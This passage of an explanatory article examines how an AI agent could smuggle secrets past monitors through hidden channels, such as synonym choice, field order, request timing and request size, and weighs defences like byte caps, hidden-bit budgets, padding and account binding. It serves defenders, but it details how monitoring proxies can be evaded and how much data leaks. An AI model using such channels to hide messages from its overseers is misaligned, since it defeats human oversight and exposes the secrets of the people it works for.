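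The synonym messages contained only one to four bits each, so a 256-bit key would need at least 64 answers even without a defence. Dimgba and Williams also caution that information may have got through even when a decoder fails, because another receiver might do better.

How much the rewriting harms legitimate work is also uncertain. The rewritten answers scored about 0.96 out of 1 on an automated measure of similarity, but that score doesn't measure whether the facts are intact or code still runs. Rephrasing may be acceptable for an email, but it could break a program or corrupt `customers.csv`.

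### What the theory of hidden messages implies

Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* defines hiding as perfect if messages with hidden data have exactly the same probability distribution as messages without it. No statistical test of the content can then reliably tell them apart, however much data or computing power the defender has.

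Ryabko and Ryabko show in *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* that a sender can achieve this under certain conditions. Suppose someone sends unrelated pictures in pairs, and each pair is equally likely to come in either order. The sender can use the order of each pair to encode one secret bit. If the sender encrypts the secret first, its bits look random, and so does the order. With groups of n different pictures, the order can carry close to log₂(n!) bits, the same quantity as in the field-order example.

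The proof assumes that the pictures are independent and come from one unchanging source. An agent's requests rarely meet these conditions, since each usually depends on the previous ones. For Ryabko and Ryabko, extending the method to sources with this kind of dependence was perhaps the main open question.

Some hidden messages are still detectable under the theory. Most programs write their JSON fields in the same order every time, so an agent that used a different order in each request would stand out. The amount an agent can hide undetectably depends on how much its ordinary messages vary. A narrow agent that always sends the same eight fields with a few permitted values can hide very little, while a general coding agent can hide far more because it writes new code and text all day.

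*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) argues that coordinated agents can make their behaviour look more innocent only by sending less hidden data. But it points out that a capable agent can choose whether to hide data in messages, timings or tool actions, and can change its method as it works.

These limits concern the content of messages. A company might still catch the agent through a log showing a script that encodes the key, or through a label that stays attached to the data. Rewording a message can also destroy data hidden in it, even when the hiding method is undetectable.

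### Timing and size

An agent can also signal through the timing and size of its requests, even if a proxy controls every word in them. For instance, a short gap between two requests could stand for 0 and a long gap for 1. The receiver needs to see when the requests were sent. The service receiving them can see this directly, and an outsider can see it if the service publishes the times, as code hosts do for changes to public projects.

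Metere found that rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a constant rate closed the channel in the test, but the monitor doesn't do this by default because it delays messages.

The test assumed that the attacker sends fast enough to fill every time slot. An agent that leaves some slots empty can still send up to one bit per slot. With one slot a minute, that is 1,440 bits a day, enough for five 256-bit keys. The monitor can hide the empty slots by sending filler messages, but this option is also off by default. Filler is awkward with a real API because the service would act on each request and might charge for it.

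An agent can send more data per request by varying the request's size. If it can choose among 100,000 lengths, each request can carry about 16.6 bits. A proxy that pads requests to ten standard sizes cuts this to about 3.3 bits. Padding works against someone who sees only the encrypted traffic, but a recipient who can read the request may be able to tell where the padding starts.

Even strict monitoring probably won't stop every bit of data from leaking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to monitor the traffic of an AI computing cluster, calls trying to do so "likely futile". According to the paper, some timing and ordering signals would likely remain, along with data hidden in model outputs and deliberate failures that look like hardware faults. The remaining risk it describes is short signals rather than the theft of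 large amounts of data.

### Why a byte cap protects a database but not a key

A cap on outgoing bytes limits leaks even when the defender doesn't know how the agent hides data. A message of n bytes can take 2⁸ⁿ different forms, so its content can convey at most 8n bits, whatever encoding or encryption the agent uses. The cap has to count everything the agent can vary, including headers, URLs and DNS queries. The agent can convey some additional bits through the timing of requests and the way it divides data among them.

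Suppose an agent can read a 500 GB database and the company lets it send 100 MB a day. Leaking the whole database uncompressed would take at least 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. If the data compresses to a tenth of its size, it would still take 500 days.

The same cap does not protect `customers.csv`, because one day's allowance is 50 times the size of the file. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so the allowance has room for more than three million copies. To block the key, the cap would have to be smaller than a normal HTTP request.

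Moskowitz and Kang made a similar point about covert channels in 1994. They described a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in the first moment and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero because capacity is a long-run rate, but the 100 bits still leak. They proposed a "small message criterion", which also considers the length of the secret and how accurately it arrives.

A budget for hidden bits, like the one in Metere's monitor, can be much tighter than a cap on bytes. At 8 hidden bits a day, a 256-bit key would take 32 days to leak, so replacing it every two weeks would leave the attacker with less than half of an expired key. But the budget depends on an estimate of hidden bits, which could miss an unfamiliar encoding. The budget also applies to each destination separately, so an attacker who can read messages at ten destinations could collect 80 bits a day.

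Keeping the key away from the agent through credential substitution is safer, but it doesn't protect other short secrets the agent has to read to do its work, such as the price in a confidential bid.

### Whether attackers need hidden channels

Hidden channels are arguably beside the point while plain uploads work. Rehberger and PromptArmor didn't need them to get files out through Anthropic's API, because the attacker's API key was enough. Complicated instructions also give the agent more chances to fail, as happened when Lan and colleagues had an agent split a secret into pieces.

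This is a good argument about priorities, since a company that hasn't yet restricted which accounts its agents can use would gain very little from standardising synonyms. The argument gets weaker once the company blocks plain uploads and scans for secrets, because an attacker then has a reason to try something harder. The necessary skill may also be getting easier to obtain. Dimgba and Williams cite research in which agents with tools built sophisticated steganographic systems.

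Hiding data in a request doesn't change who receives it. If the agent hides a key in the field order of a request to the company's own account at `api.example.com`, the key reaches the service's operator but not an outside attacker. Account binding therefore protects against many hidden messages as well as plain ones. It doesn't protect against them when outsiders can read what the agent writes or see when it acts, as can happen with public repositories, search queries and shared files.

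A company can start by removing invisible characters and putting fields in a fixed order. These steps take little effort and rarely affect legitimate work, so they make sense even if attacks that hide data in requests are rare. Rewriting all text and sending it at a constant rate is much more disruptive. It is probably worthwhile only for an agent that handles a short, very valuable secret and also has to write where outsiders can read.
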